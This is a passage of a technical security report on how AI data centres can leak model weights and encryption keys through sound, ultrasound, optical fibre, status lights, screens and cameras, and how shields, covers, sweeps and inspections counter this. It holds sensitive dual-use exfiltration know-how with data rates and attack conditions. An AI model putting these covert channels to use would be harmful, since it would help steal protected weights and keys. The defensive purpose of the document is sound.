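Early listening attacks mostly exploited moving parts. *PIXHELL* (2025) lists examples involving dot-matrix printers, 3D printers and the Enigma cipher machine. Ordinary electronics also make noise, because the coils and capacitors that regulate a processor's voltage vibrate as its power use changes. People sometimes hear this as a faint whine.

In *RSA Key Extraction via Low-Bandwidth Acoustic Cryptanalysis*, Genkin, Shamir and Tromer (2013) used this noise to recover a full 4,096-bit key for RSA, a common encryption method, within an hour. The attack worked from 30 centimetres away with a mobile phone and from 4 metres with a sensitive microphone in a $40 plastic dish.

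A microphone picks up at most a few hundred thousand vibrations a second, too few to capture the individual steps of a processor that performs billions. The researchers therefore sent the laptop specially constructed encrypted messages. One bit of the key determined whether many zeros appeared in the calculation, and the processor repeated the effect thousands of times, which changed the sound for several tenths of a second. In one example, a strong tone appeared at 35.2 kHz if the bit was 0 and at 38.1 kHz if it was 1. The researchers then designed the next message to reveal the next bit. They could submit the messages by email because the laptop's email program decrypted incoming messages automatically.

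The result applied to only one encryption program, GnuPG, and mainly to old laptops, whose ageing components tended to be noisier. GnuPG's developers released a corrected version when the researchers published. A standard defence called blinding combines each incoming message with a random number, so the attacker no longer controls what the processor calculates. The researchers did not attack the 256-bit keys that encrypt stored files, which are of a different type.

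A site should therefore use software with blinding on any machine that holds RSA keys, and prevent outsiders from submitting messages for it to decrypt. It should also keep microphones out of range. Sound weakens by 20 dB when the distance increases tenfold, and air absorbs high frequencies as well, so an attacker would probably need a microphone inside the hall. Genkin and colleagues suggest that someone could rent space in a shared data centre and send in a server containing a good microphone, which is a risk that a company leasing part of a hall has to take seriously.

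Equipment that passes a radio emissions test may still leak information through sound. Genkin and colleagues note that computers certified to the strictest level of TEMPEST/1-92, the test standard that the SL5 draft uses, have ample ventilation holes. They recorded a computer's sound through a double layer of radio-blocking honeycomb, but a sheet of cardboard over the honeycomb blocked the sound. Cardboard would also block the air, so a real vent needs a duct with bends. By 2013, the US government had cancelled its test standards for sound, which dated from 1970 and dealt with mechanical equipment. The researchers found no public replacement that covers electronic components.

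### What AI hardware might give away

No public study appears to have recovered anything about a neural network from the sound of a GPU or its power supply. In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, Maia and colleagues measured a magnetic field, not sound. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes recordings of 17 AI models on an Nvidia H200, a data-centre GPU, made with a current probe on the GPU's power cables.

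There are still good reasons to expect some leakage. *SoK* (2023), a survey of acoustic attacks, notes that the power circuits in any digital device whose current varies with its workload can turn those variations into sound. In one attack it covers, researchers reconstructed what was on a screen from the hum of its power supply, though they used a large parabolic collector. In another, fan noise revealed how much power a computer was using. An accelerator draws far more current than a laptop processor, and its fans or pumps respond to load.

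Sound changes too slowly to reveal individual multiplications, so recovering weights from it looks very unlikely. Genkin and colleagues could slow the signal down because they controlled the input and knew the program's weaknesses. An attacker listening to a large model would need a comparable trick for each of billions of weights. A model's layers are a more plausible target. A microphone that records up to 20 kHz can follow changes that last about a tenth of a millisecond, which might be enough to time the longer steps. An owner can test this by changing one layer and comparing recordings made beside the rack.

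### Does the noise of the hall help?

Noise in a data hall masks conversations better than it masks the sounds of electronic components. Speech and fan noise occupy much the same frequencies, so a loud hall makes words hard to pick out. The component sounds that are useful to an eavesdropper are mostly above 10 kHz, and the eavesdropper can filter out everything below that. This would remove the main tone of a seven-blade server fan turning 15,000 times a minute, for example, which is at 1.75 kHz. Pump noise is usually even lower.

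Genkin and colleagues found that running other work on the processor at the same time could even help the attacker. In one test, the extra work lowered the signal from 35–38 kHz to 32–35 kHz, where a more sensitive microphone could pick it up. They also expect that an attacker could tell several computers apart by their position or by small differences in their sound. This is much less certain in a hall with thousands of identical accelerators, and nobody appears to have tested it there.

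Fans interfere with the attack when they blow air across the microphone. When the researchers put a microphone in the airflow from a laptop, the turbulence produced strong noise at all frequencies, so they paused the attack until the fan switched off. Fans in a busy air-cooled rack may never switch off, but the attacker can move the microphone out of the airflow, and liquid cooling removes much of this noise anyway. The hall's noise can hinder an eavesdropper, but an owner should not rely on it for security. Deliberate masking noise would have to cover the high frequencies and would need testing for its effect on staff.

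### Software that uses fans and loudspeakers

Malicious software can transmit data through any part of a computer that makes noise. An attack called Fansmitter speeds up and slows down a cooling fan, and a nearby phone picks up the sound. At 0.25 bit/s, the rate that Zhan and colleagues list for fans, sending a 256-bit key takes about 17 minutes, and sending the weights of a trillion-parameter model takes about a million years. Loudspeakers are roughly a thousand times faster, which is still far too slow for weights. Genkin and colleagues mention earlier work by LeMay and Tan, who used the noise of electronic components.

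Servers don't need loudspeakers, so the owner can order servers without them or remove the small beepers from the circuit boards. Fans can't carry a message if they run at a fixed speed or if software on the server can't control them. With no microphones in the hall, an attacker can't receive messages sent by any of these methods.

### Ultrasound through air, metal and water

Purpose-built transmitters are far faster. The table gives the best published rates and how long it would take at each rate to send a trillion-parameter model with 8-bit weights. Jiang and Wright reported the result for air, Lawry and colleagues reported the one for thick steel, and MIRI's survey cites the others.

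| Path | Rate | Time for the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 m of air | 800 kbit/s | 116 days |
| 11 m of air | 45 kbit/s | 5.6 years |
| 63.5 mm of steel | 17.37 Mbit/s | 5.3 days |
| 50 mm of aluminium | 2 Mbit/s | 46 days |
| Layers of steel, water and steel | 4 Mbit/s | 23 days |
| Two 5 mm steel plates with 100 mm of fluid between them | 19.2 kbit/s | 13 years |

The experiments with metal used transducers coupled with gel to clean, flat surfaces. Data transfer between racks would probably be slower, because the signals would have to cross painted panels and bolted joints. But the conditions in the steel experiment are easy to reproduce on a radio shield. Someone could fix a transmitter to the inside of a steel wall and a receiver to the outside, and the metal that blocks radio would carry the signal. The owner therefore has to control and inspect both faces of the shield. USACE recommends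 a 1-metre gap between a large shield and the outer wall of the building, which gives access to the shield's outer face. The air in the gap also stops most of the vibration.

Sound passes poorly between air and metal. MIRI estimates that a single metal panel reduces sound by about 88 dB, assuming each surface reflects nearly all of it. A thin sheet lets more through because it moves as a whole. For 1 millimetre of steel, the standard mass-based formula gives a reduction of about 67 dB at 40 kHz but only 35 dB at 1 kHz. The steel still blocks enough ultrasound that openings matter more. MIRI estimates that each right-angle bend in a duct removes another 15 to 25 dB at ultrasonic frequencies, and it advises against vents that face each other.

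The defender can also jam ultrasound and listen for hidden transmitters during brief random pauses in the jamming, as with radio. MIRI expects this to work particularly well because sound travels slowly. A transmitter 3 metres away can't detect the pause until about 9 milliseconds after it starts, and anything it sends in that time still reaches the defender's sensor. An ultrasonic transmitter is also hard to explain away if an inspector finds one, because AI servers have no legitimate use for it.

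To stop vibration from travelling between racks, MIRI recommends leaving air between them and standing them on isolating mounts. An ideal mount passes this fraction of the movement:

fraction passed ≈ 1 / ((f / f₀)² − 1)

Here f is the frequency of the vibration and f₀ is the frequency at which the rack naturally bounces on its mounts. If f₀ is 10 Hz, a vibration at 1 kHz loses about 80 dB. Real mounts do worse at high frequencies because sound travels through the rubber or springs. Vibration also bypasses the mounts through any rigid connection, including earthquake bolts, cable trays and steel pipes. Flexible hoses and cable loops should replace these where safety rules allow.

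A flexible hose interrupts vibrations in a pipe's wall, but only a break in the water, such as MIRI's open tank, would stop vibrations in the water itself. No published test shows how fast vibrations can carry data along a cooling pipe, so an owner could start by putting an ultrasonic sensor on the pipe where it leaves the hall. A sensor is easier to add to an existing cooling system than an open tank, and it would show whether ultrasonic signals are leaving through the pipe.

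### Optical fibre as a microphone

Optical fibre responds to sound, even though it doesn't pick up electrical signals. In distributed acoustic sensing, an instrument sends laser pulses down a fibre, and tiny flaws in the glass scatter some of the light back. Vibration stretches the fibre slightly and changes the returning light, so an instrument with access to only one end can locate and record the vibration from kilometres away.

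MIRI reports that one commercial instrument has an acoustic bandwidth of 50 kHz. It infers a signal about 25 dB above the noise from a recent experiment with a source 2 metres from the fibre. Direct contact with the fibre would avoid 30 dB of loss in the air. If those levels held across the whole band, the capacity would be about 415 kbit/s through the air and 910 kbit/s with direct contact. MIRI expects megabits per second from better hardware, but nobody has demonstrated such a link.

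Even existing fibre could expose speech, because a cable above a meeting room may run to a telecoms cabinet that the company doesn't control. Cables that leave the site should avoid meeting rooms and should not touch racks or pipes. Equipment at the site boundary can also convert the light to an electrical signal and back, which keeps laser pulses sent from outside from reaching the fibre indoors.

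The National Counterintelligence and Security Center tells sites to disconnect, cap and label spare fibres, but someone at the other end can still use a capped fibre as a sensor. Operators worried about deliberate listening should remove spare fibres that leave the building, or cut them where they enter.

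## Covering indicator lights, screens and windows

Light is easier to contain than radio or sound, because any opaque surface stops it. A rack's status lights can carry data to anyone who can see them. At the fastest published rate, a single light would take years to send a large model's weights, but it could send an encryption key in a fraction of a second.

### Why a small light can leak

Most status lights are light-emitting diodes (LEDs), which switch on or off in tens of nanoseconds. *LED-it-GO* notes that people can't see a light flicker above about 400 blinks a second, so an LED can send thousands of bits a second while appearing steady.

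Some devices drive an LED from the data line it monitors, so the light repeats the data bit by bit. In others, the LED draws unregulated current from the main power supply, so its brightness changes slightly with the processor's workload. Software also controls many lights, directly or indirectly, and malicious software can use them to send any data.

### Sorting a rack's lights

*Information Leakage from Optical Emanations* (Loughry and Umphress, 2002) divides indicators into classes that still work well for an inventory. This report adds the examples from AI racks.

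| Class | What the light follows | Risk | Likely examples in an AI rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | The state of the device | Low | Power and fault lights |
| II | How active the device is | Medium | Network port and drive lights |
| III | The data itself | High | Transmit and receive lights on slow serial lines |

The researchers held a light sensor against 164 indicators on 39 devices and found that 14 of the devices had a Class III light. They then placed a few modems 5 to 38 metres from a sensor with a lens 10 centimetres wide, and could read the data from at least 20 metres. These long-range tests ran at up to 19.2 kbit/s. The researchers also reported error-free recovery at 56 kbit/s and expected the method to work up to about 10 Mbit/s. Flickering artificial light interfered more than sunlight, which adds steady brightness that is easy to subtract.

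None of the Ethernet cards tested was Class III, probably because their circuits stretch each flash to several milliseconds to make it visible. A modern 400 Gbit/s link is also about 40,000 times too fast for an LED to follow. The lights to look for are on older and slower equipment, such as sensors, building controls and serial consoles, which may carry an administrator's password.

Encryption devices need particular care. The manual for the InfoLock 2811, an encryption device that banks used, shows its data lights wired to the unencrypted side, where they would reveal the data the device was meant to protect. A site that encrypts its outgoing links should check how the lights on its own encryptors are wired.

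Later experiments showed that even a Class I power light can leak a key, and that software can turn a harmless light into a transmitter. The inventory should therefore also record whether software can control each light and whether its brightness follows the workload.

### Lights that malicious software controls

The software in *LED-it-GO* couldn't switch a computer's hard-drive light directly, so it read small blocks of data from the drive. Each read lit the LED for as little as 0.18 milliseconds. The program needed only ordinary user privileges, and the drive light blinks so often in normal use that nobody would notice the extra flashes. A light sensor within several metres received up to 4 kbit/s. The researchers could also see the signal at night from 20 metres away, outside the building, but *LED-it-GO* gives no data rate for that distance.

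In *xLED*, Guri, Zadov and colleagues (2017) sent data through the lights on three home Wi-Fi routers by changing the router's built-in software or logging in to it over the network. One light sent more than 1 kbit/s to a sensor. With seven lights, the sensor could distinguish eight levels of brightness lasting 300 microseconds each, which implies about 10 kbit/s. Isolated networks seldom use such routers, but the researchers were studying the lights rather than the model of router.

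Cameras are slower because they need two or three frames to register each bit. A security camera recording 30 frames a second received 15 bit/s from one light, and a sports camera at up to 240 frames a second received up to 120 bit/s. The table shows how long a transmission would take at these rates and at the 100 kbit/s that LaserShark reached with an office telephone.

| Light and receiver | Rate | 256-bit key | Trillion-parameter model, 8 bits per weight |
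|---|---|---|---|
| One light, security camera | 15 bit/s | 17 seconds | 17,000 years |
| Hard-drive light, light sensor | 4 kbit/s | 0.06 seconds | 63 years |
| Telephone light, light sensor | 100 kbit/s | 0.003 seconds | 2.5 years |

But a camera can follow many lights at once. If it could distinguish 1,000 of them, the combined rate would be 15 kbit/s at 30 frames a second and 120 kbit/s at 240. At the higher rate, leaking the model would take about two years. The attacker would have to control all the machines and have a clear view of every light, so this is an unlikely way to steal weights, and stealing keys is much more realistic.

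### Keys from a power light

In *Video-Based Cryptanalysis*, Nassi, Iluz and colleagues extracted a smart card's 256-bit signing key by filming the card reader's power light from 16 metres away with an internet-connected security camera. They did this without putting any software on the target.

An ordinary video has far too few frames for this, but most cameras have a rolling shutter, which records each frame one row at a time. If the light fills the picture, every row measures its brightness separately, so a camera recording 60 frames a second can take about 60,000 measurements a second.

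The conditions for this attack were demanding. According to *Hackers can steal cryptographic keys by video-recording power LEDs 60 feet away*, an Ars Technica article reposted by Cyber@BGU, the recording lasted 65 minutes, and the card reader had to use the key constantly throughout. The room lights had to be off at the full 60 feet but could stay on when the camera was about 2 metres away. The card also ran cryptographic software with a known flaw. Nassi and colleagues attribute the underlying weakness to that software rather than the light, and recommend updating it. Schneier (2023), in *Power LED Side-Channel Attack*, praised the work but didn't expect it to recover keys in the real world soon.

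A dedicated light sensor does better than a camera. In *Optical Cryptanalysis*, Nassi, Vayner and colleagues (2023) attached one to a telescope and recovered keys from up to 25 metres away, with equipment costing a few thousand dollars. They recovered one of the keys, a 4,096-bit RSA key, by adapting Genkin and colleagues' microphone attack. To test how closely power lights follow the supply voltage, they added a 20-millivolt ripple to the 5-volt supply of two small computers and two USB hubs. The lights followed the ripple up to 500 kHz, the highest frequency tested.

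A light on a connected device can also reveal a computer's activity. The light on a USB hub connected to one of the small computers gave a slightly clearer signal of that activity than the computer's own power light. Someone who tapes over a server's lights should therefore also check the devices plugged into it.

### What an AI server's lights might show

Nobody appears to have published a test of the lights on an AI server. The closest work is *Exploiting HDMI and USB Ports for GPU Side-Channel Insights* (2024), which inferred what a GPU was running from the power available at a computer's HDMI and USB ports. This suggests that a GPU's workload can affect the power supplied to any device plugged into those ports, including one with a power light, though the paper didn't measure light.

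If an indicator light's brightness followed its power supply at hundreds of kilohertz, it could show changes lasting a few microseconds, which might be enough to measure how long each of a model's layers takes to run. Servers may isolate their lights from the power supply better than cheap consumer devices do. The owner can check this by pointing a light sensor at each type of light during the radio and sound tests.

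Many racks also have power strips with digital displays that show the load. Kimpson and colleagues needed only two power readings a second to recognise training, so a display that updates that often could reveal it. The simplest remedy is to turn the display off and read the load over the management network.

### Speech from a power light or a lamp

Power lights on loudspeakers can leak speech. In *Glowworm Attack*, Nassi, Pirutin and colleagues recovered speech from these lights with good intelligibility from 15 metres away and fair intelligibility from 35 metres. About half the devices they analysed were vulnerable. The light's brightness varies with the sound the speakers play, so in a video call an eavesdropper would hear the remote participants, not the people in the room.

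An earlier attack, Lamphone, picks up speech in the room itself. Sound makes a light bulb vibrate slightly, and an optical sensor detects the resulting changes in its light. Taping over power lights doesn't help against this. A meeting room needs covered windows, and lamps fixed to the ceiling are probably safer than hanging ones.

*Glowworm Attack* says that video cameras are too slow to recover speech. Later work by the same group weakens that claim, because a camera's rolling shutter can take 60,000 measurements a second, which is more than speech requires. But the camera records nothing between frames. In one test with a phone, these gaps made up about 40 per cent of the time, so any recovered speech would be badly broken up.

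### Sending data in through a light

An LED also generates a small current when light shines on it. Loughry (2019), in *Oops! Had the silly thing in reverse*, tested ten loose LEDs and found that seven responded strongly. Modern microcontrollers let software change a pin from an output to an input, so malicious software could turn an indicator into a receiver. Loughry estimated that such a receiver could take in nearly 1 Mbit/s. LaserShark used a laser to send data into a device through an LED.

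An attacker could use this to send new instructions to malicious software inside an isolated site, but would first have to install that software. Loughry also proposed using light to disturb a processor without any malicious software, but had not yet tried it. An opaque cover blocks signals in both directions.

### The site's own cameras

A security camera may already have the view an attacker needs. The attacker can take over the camera, as Nassi and colleagues assumed, or obtain its recordings later. Stored video of an aisle therefore needs protection even if nobody can hack the camera.

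Lowering a camera's frame rate does little to protect keys. At two frames per bit, a camera recording 5 frames a second still receives 2.5 bit/s from one light, enough for a 256-bit key in under two minutes. The camera's placement and lens matter more. The rolling-shutter method requires the light to fill the picture, so a fixed wide-angle camera is much safer than one that an attacker can turn and zoom remotely. The camera should point along the aisle towards the door, with the rack fronts edge-on, and operators should check its picture for visible lights.

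Cameras can also transmit data. *CTRL-ALT-LED* (2019) cites a covert channel that used security cameras and infrared light, which people can't see. Many cameras have infrared lamps for filming in the dark, but a site that keeps its aisles lit doesn't need the lamps.

The ban on cameras in Thiergart and colleagues' Red Zones avoids these problems. A commercial site that wants to keep its aisle cameras could cover the lights instead. Visitors' cameras are harder to control. At 15 bit/s, smart glasses recording one light for 20 minutes could collect 18,000 bits, the equivalent of 70 keys.

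### Choosing a remedy

The materials for covering lights cost almost nothing. The main drawback is that technicians use the lights to find failed parts, and without them may pull the wrong machine from a rack of identical ones. The table lists the remedies in a sensible order of preference.

| Remedy | Cost to the technician | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Switch the light off in firmware | Has to read faults on a management screen | Malicious firmware can switch it back on |
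| Slow or smooth its signal | Little, since the light still works | Software can still send data slowly |
| Fit an opaque cover | Has to lift it to see the light | Falls off, leaks at the edges or stays open |
| Close a solid rack door | Has to open the door | Protects nothing during repairs |
| Remove the line of sight | None | Cameras and people inside can still see |

An operator can use firmware (the software built into a device) to switch off the lights across a whole hall quickly, and can turn on a single light when a technician needs to find a machine. Guri and colleagues showed that modified firmware can control the lights, so the owner should also disconnect or cover the LEDs on machines that hold keys.

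Slowing an indicator light's response works well against accidental leaks. Loughry and Umphress calculate that a light no longer reveals the data if each flash lasts more than one and a half times as long as a bit, which is 0.16 milliseconds at 9,600 bit/s. They prefer to stretch the flash to the length of a whole character, about 1 millisecond. This turns a Class III light into a Class II light, which malicious software can still use to send data by timing its activity. Even a light that a fixed clock updates only once a second could carry 1 bit/s, enough to leak a key within minutes.

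Power lights need a different circuit. Cyber@BGU's article lists a capacitor that smooths the supply to the LED, or an amplifier between the LED and the power line. Either change is the manufacturer's job, so a buyer should ask for it when ordering and cover the power lights on existing equipment.

Random blinking could hide a message sent through a drive's indicator light. *LED-it-GO* suggests a background program that reads from the drive at random, but this uses some of the drive's throughput and makes the light useless to technicians. Covering the light is simpler and more reliable.

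Radio shielding may already solve much of the problem. A solid metal door blocks light, and MIRI's ducts with two right-angle bends leave no direct view inside. The honeycomb in NAVFAC's guide has cells four times as deep as they are wide, so the lights are visible through it only from within about 14 degrees of straight on.

### Testing a cover

A cover that looks black may still let infrared through. The human eye sees little beyond a wavelength of about 700 nanometres, while the sensor that Loughry and Umphress used responds up to 1,100. Ordinary status lights emit little infrared, but Loughry and Umphress warn that an attacker could hide an infrared LED in the same package as a visible one, where only strong magnification would reveal it.

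To test a cover, a technician can darken the room, make the light blink at a known rate and look for that rate in the output of an infrared-sensitive sensor. The technician should also test a sample of the same tape with a blinking infrared LED behind it, since a normal status light wouldn't show whether the tape lets infrared through. The technician should then move the sensor around the edges of the installed cover. Many servers use clear plastic rods to carry light from the circuit board to the front panel, and these rods can also leak light sideways through air vents.

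The test should be done much closer than any eavesdropper could get. Light weakens with the square of distance, so a bare sensor 2 centimetres away receives a million times as much light as it would at 20 metres. A 10-centimetre lens collects about 7,900 times as much light as a bare 1-square-millimetre sensor, so an eavesdropper using that lens at 20 metres would still receive less than a hundredth of the light that the tester does. If the tester finds nothing at 2 centimetres, the cover has a comfortable margin.

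### Screens, windows and reflections

A screen in a staff room usually gives away more than any status light, because an eavesdropper can simply read it. The smallest detail that a telescope can make out is roughly

detail = 1.22 × wavelength × distance / lens width

In green light, a lens 10 centimetres wide can resolve details of half a millimetre from about 75 metres, which is enough to read ordinary text. A 30-centimetre lens can do the same from over 200 metres in still air. Screens should therefore face away from windows and doors. Glass partitions, framed pictures and glossy tables can reflect the screens, so someone should check the view from outside after dark with the screens on.

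Malicious software can also transmit data through a screen. *Mind The Gap* (2024), a survey of leaks from isolated computers, describes screens that send data by flickering. Another method, VisiSploit, hides an image in the display that people don't notice but a camera can recover. It sends less than 100 bit/s, but that is enough to leak an encryption key within seconds. Loughry and Umphress sent 150 bit/s through one keyboard light and up to 450 bit/s through three, using a program that started only after four hours without typing. Turning off screens and unplugging keyboards at night would stop transmissions timed for an empty office.

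Light can leak information even when the direct view is blocked. Loughry and Umphress cite a 2002 experiment by Kuhn that reconstructed the picture on an old cathode-ray screen from its diffuse glow. Those screens drew the picture one point at a time, so the method doesn't carry over directly to flat panels. In a simulation with unrealistically little noise, Loughry and Umphress also began to separate the signals of ten status lights from their combined glow. A strip of light under a door could therefore leak data in principle, though nobody appears to have recovered any from the glow of a real server hall.

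The best remedy for existing windows is a wall or a fixed opaque panel. *LED-it-GO* lists special window film as an expensive option that doesn't protect against cameras inside. Clear double glazing doesn't stop a camera, because Nassi and colleagues filmed the card reader through it. Commercial data centres may also have glazed doors and viewing windows for customers, and neighbouring tenants in a shared hall may see through a mesh cage.

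The room's lamps can transmit data if software controls them. *Visible-Spectrum Optical Covert Channels in Commodity Smart Lighting* (2026) examines this risk in smart lamps. A lamp is much brighter than a status light and easier to see from outside, so lamps in a secure area should use ordinary switches.

### Whether covers matter in a windowless hall

If a hall has no windows or cameras, and nobody outside can see in when the door opens, covering every light adds little security. An eavesdropper would have to bring in a light sensor and then either retrieve it or find another way to send the data out. Someone who can do that could also use other methods, such as a radio receiver or a probe inside a rack.

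Covers are still useful in a few cases. A honeycomb door on a shielded rack blocks radio, but the rack's lights can be seen from directly in front, so malicious software could use them to signal to a device hidden across the aisle. Loughry and Umphress point out that an unused optical fibre can pick up light from the room and carry it out, which is another reason to cap or remove spare fibres. Covers also help if phones or smart glasses get past the search at the door.

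A reasonable policy for such a hall is to remove or slow every Class III light, disconnect or cover the lights on machines that hold keys, and leave the other lights working for the technicians. If the hall has aisle cameras, a window or neighbours behind a mesh wall, the owner should cover all the lights within view.

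## Testing, inspecting and maintaining the site

Most faults in a radio shield are invisible. A door seal can look clean and still leak radio signals at one corner, so the owner has to measure the finished room's shielding with a transmitter on one side of the wall and a receiver on the other.

### Testing the shield

Builders should look for leaks while they can still reach every seam. NAVFAC requires them to check the bare metal box with a leak detector, or "sniffer". Technicians send a current across the shield through leads at opposite corners and run a handheld receiver along each seam. Wherever the reading jumps by more than 10 dB, they mark the spot, repair it and test it again. The leads stay in place, so staff can repeat the check years later.

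The acceptance test comes after the doors, filters, vents and pipes are in:

1. The tester lists the frequencies, test points and pass limits in a plan, which the owner approves before testing starts.
2. The tester checks that the equipment can measure a large enough loss. NAVSEA, the US Navy's ship-systems command, has testers do this by measuring the signal with no barrier in the way.
3. With the antennas a set distance apart in the open, the tester records the strength of the received signal. This is the reference reading.
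4. The tester repeats the measurement through the wall at the same power and frequency, turning the antennas until the signal is strongest.
5. The difference between the two readings in decibels is the attenuation at that point.

ASTM (2021), a US standards body, puts the transmitter outside the room and the receiver inside. NSA prefers the reverse, which matches the direction of a leak. Either way, radio waves reflect off the metal walls and reinforce or cancel one another. Nyffeler found that the resulting resonances can change the field inside a metal enclosure by more than 40 dB. Testers could easily miss a leak if they leave the antennas in one place, so they should move the antennas around each test point and record the highest reading.

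NSA requires tests around the whole door frame and at ducts, filters and accessible joints. It also requires at least one test point for every 180 square feet (17 square metres) of surface, including the floor and ceiling. A room 10 metres square and 3 metres high has 320 square metres of surface, so it needs about 20 of these points. A large hall with 23,000 square metres of shielding would need nearly 1,400, and testing each one at all 13 of NSA's combinations of field and frequency would take about 18,000 readings. ASTM warns that thoroughly testing a single room may take several days.

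The main civilian alternative is IEEE 299, *Standard Method for Measuring the Effectiveness of Electromagnetic Shielding Enclosures* (2006), which covers 9 kHz to 18 GHz. The owner chooses the test frequencies and pass limits, so a claim that a room "passed IEEE 299" means little unless it states them. The 2006 edition is now inactive, and a new contract should name the current one.

### A worked example

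Suppose a room has to provide 60 dB of attenuation at 1.7 GHz, the frequency of one GPU's memory clock. The reference reading is −20 dBm (20 dB below one milliwatt), and the receiver's own noise is at −110 dBm. The equipment can therefore measure at most 90 dB, which is enough for this test but not to verify a claim of 100 dB.

| Test point | Reading | Attenuation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of a wall panel | −101 dBm | 81 dB | Pass |
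| Seam between wall and floor | −93 dBm | 73 dB | Pass |
| Honeycomb vent | −90 dBm | 70 dB | Pass |
| Power filter | −87 dBm | 67 dB | Pass |
| Centre of the door | −92 dBm | 72 dB | Pass |
| Bottom corner of the door | −72 dBm | 52 dB | Fail |

The lowest attenuation measured sets the room's rating, so this room is rated at 52 dB and fails the 60 dB requirement. If the technician replaces a bent spring finger at that corner of the door and the received signal falls to −84 dBm, attenuation there rises to 64 dB. The room then passes at this frequency, with only 4 dB to spare for wear. The tester still has to retest the door at the other frequencies, because gaps leak more at higher ones.

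Power filters need their own test. NSA has the contractor run them at full load for ten hours before measuring them. They may lower the voltage by no more than 2 per cent, and their cases may get no more than 25 °C hotter than the room. The specification wrongly converts the temperature limit to 77 °F, which is the equivalent of a reading of 25 °C, when a rise of 25 °C is a rise of 45 °F. A contractor who used the Fahrenheit figure could accept a filter that runs 43 °C hotter than the room.

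NSA also checks that the shield touches the building's metal only through its ground wire. With that wire disconnected, the resistance between the shield and the building's metal must be at least 10 million ohms. A lower reading means that a pipe, rod or bolt also connects the two, and signals could leave along it. Metal cooling pipes would make a data hall fail this test unless they had insulating sections. NAVFAC requires an insulating section at least 15 centimetres long in each pipe and duct, just outside the shield.

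### Why the machines need a separate test

An attenuation test uses a transmitter of known strength to measure how much the wall weakens a radio signal. It can't show whether a 60 dB reduction is enough, because that depends on how strongly the machines radiate. An emissions test measures that radiation while the machines are running.

Suppose the accelerators' signal would be 30 dB above the noise at the fence without a shield. A 60 dB shield reduces it to 30 dB below the noise, where a 1 MHz band can carry about 1.4 kbit/s. If the company then installs new accelerators that radiate 20 dB more strongly, the shield still passes its test at 60 dB, but the signal is only 10 dB below the noise and the band can carry about 140 kbit/s.

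Testing only the emissions is just as risky. If a tester outside the hall detects nothing, the machines may just be emitting weak signals, and a planted transmitter could still get a strong one out through a bad door. A site that depends on its shield therefore needs to test both the shield and the emissions. For the emissions test, staff can start and stop a job in a known pattern while the tester looks for that pattern outside.

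### Testing for sound and light

In the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's sound test, trained testers close every door and put a loudspeaker 1.8 metres from the wall and 1.2 metres above the floor. They play sound through it at the frequencies and level of loud speech while checking many points along the wall, including doors and air returns. They can state the result as a Noise Isolation Class (NIC), which rates the difference in sound level between two finished spaces. Sound Group 3 requires NIC 40 and Sound Group 4 requires NIC 45.

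Suppose the level is 85 dB inside, 42 dB outside the middle of the wall and 49 dB outside the door. The differences are 43 dB and 36 dB, so the wall meets Sound Group 3 but the door doesn't. (A real NIC combines readings from several frequency bands.) The building has to be quiet during the test, as it does when staff set the level of masking noise. The speech test doesn't measure how well the room blocks ultrasound. If hidden ultrasonic transmitters are a concern, staff should repeat the test with a 40 kHz source and a suitable sensor.

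There appears to be no published standard for a lights-off check, but the method is simple. At night, staff put a bright lamp inside the hall and turn off the lights outside. They make the lamp blink at a known rate so that the inspector can tell it apart from exit signs that have to stay lit. The inspector waits about 20 minutes for their eyes to adjust, then looks at every door, vent, window and cable opening from outside. A line of light under a door is a fail. The inspector then checks each opening with an infrared-sensitive detector, as when testing a light cover. Staff should move the lamp around the hall during the check, because a vent that hides one rack may give a clear view of another.

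### Sweeping for hidden devices

Governments call the search for planted devices technical surveillance countermeasures, or TSCM. A sweep team searches walls, ceilings, furniture and cables by hand, scans for radio signals and traces any wire it can't explain. It may also use a detector that sends out a radio signal and picks up the harmonics that electronic components return, even when a device is switched off. The detector works well on a plasterboard wall but is nearly useless on a server rack, because the rack is full of legitimate components.

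The best time to sweep a hall for hidden listening devices is after the builders leave and before the racks arrive. Later sweeps should follow major repairs and any unexplained entry. Nobody should discuss a planned sweep in the room, since a listener could switch the device off to avoid detection.

In SCIFs, only teams that the US government has established or sponsored may do this work, and their members must have completed approved training. A private company has to hire a commercial team, and should test it by hiding a few harmless devices and counting how many the team finds.

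### Continuous radio monitoring

A sweep can miss a device that transmits once a week. Permanent receivers cover the time between sweeps, but an ordinary scanner monitors only part of the spectrum at once. Suppose a scanner steps through 6 GHz in 300 slices of 20 MHz, and a device sends a 256-bit key at 1 Mbit/s once a day. Each burst lasts a quarter of a millisecond, so the scanner has about one chance in 300 of being on the right slice and will take about ten months on average to detect the device. Receivers that record the whole band at once avoid this problem but cost more and produce far more data.

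Phones are easier to detect, with some exceptions. A phone transmits to a mobile network only after it has received a signal from a mast, so its cellular radio may not transmit inside a well-shielded room. It may still send Wi-Fi or Bluetooth signals, but in flight mode it can record sound and video without transmitting. SCIF rules list phone detectors as an optional measure for sites that allow some devices in. The detectors work better in the vestibule, outside the shield, and they don't replace lockers and searches.

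Some legitimate devices will also set off alarms, such as hearing aids and insulin pumps, which often use Bluetooth. SCIF rules provide for a technical review of medical devices before staff bring them in. The monitoring team needs a list of the approved devices so that false alarms don't lead it to ignore real ones.

Several companies sell sensor networks that they say can detect and locate phones and other wireless devices throughout a building. There appear to be no public independent tests of such a system in a hall of AI accelerators, where metal racks make signals hard to locate. A buyer should ask for a blind trial, in which someone hides a weak transmitter in different places and switches it on at random times. If the system detects 30 out of 30 transmissions, it probably misses fewer than one in ten of that kind. The trial should also include a count of false alarms over several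 ordinary weeks.

MIRI suggests letting people know that sensors are present without revealing how sensitive they are, so that an attacker has to assume the worst.

### Inspecting incoming hardware

Radio monitoring can't find a device that isn't transmitting or that sends its data over the site's own cables, so the owner has to inspect equipment before it enters the hall. A visual check takes minutes and can find an extra cable or circuit board. Opening a server finds more but takes it out of service. X-rays show the inside of sealed parts, and an inspector compares the image with one of a known good unit, as electronics buyers already do to find counterfeits. Dismantling a part is the most thorough method but usually destroys it, so MIRI suggests reserving it for cheaper parts that make good hiding places.

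Thiergart and colleagues call for critical hardware to be physically inspected by X-ray, material analysis and electrical testing, before first use and periodically afterwards. They separately require tests on a sample of accelerators to confirm that the security features work, for example that the chip rejects unsigned code. This second rule concerns how the chip behaves, although MIRI cites both rules as support for X-rays. A unit could pass that test with a radio transmitter soldered to its board. The draft doesn't set a sample size or an interval for either inspection.

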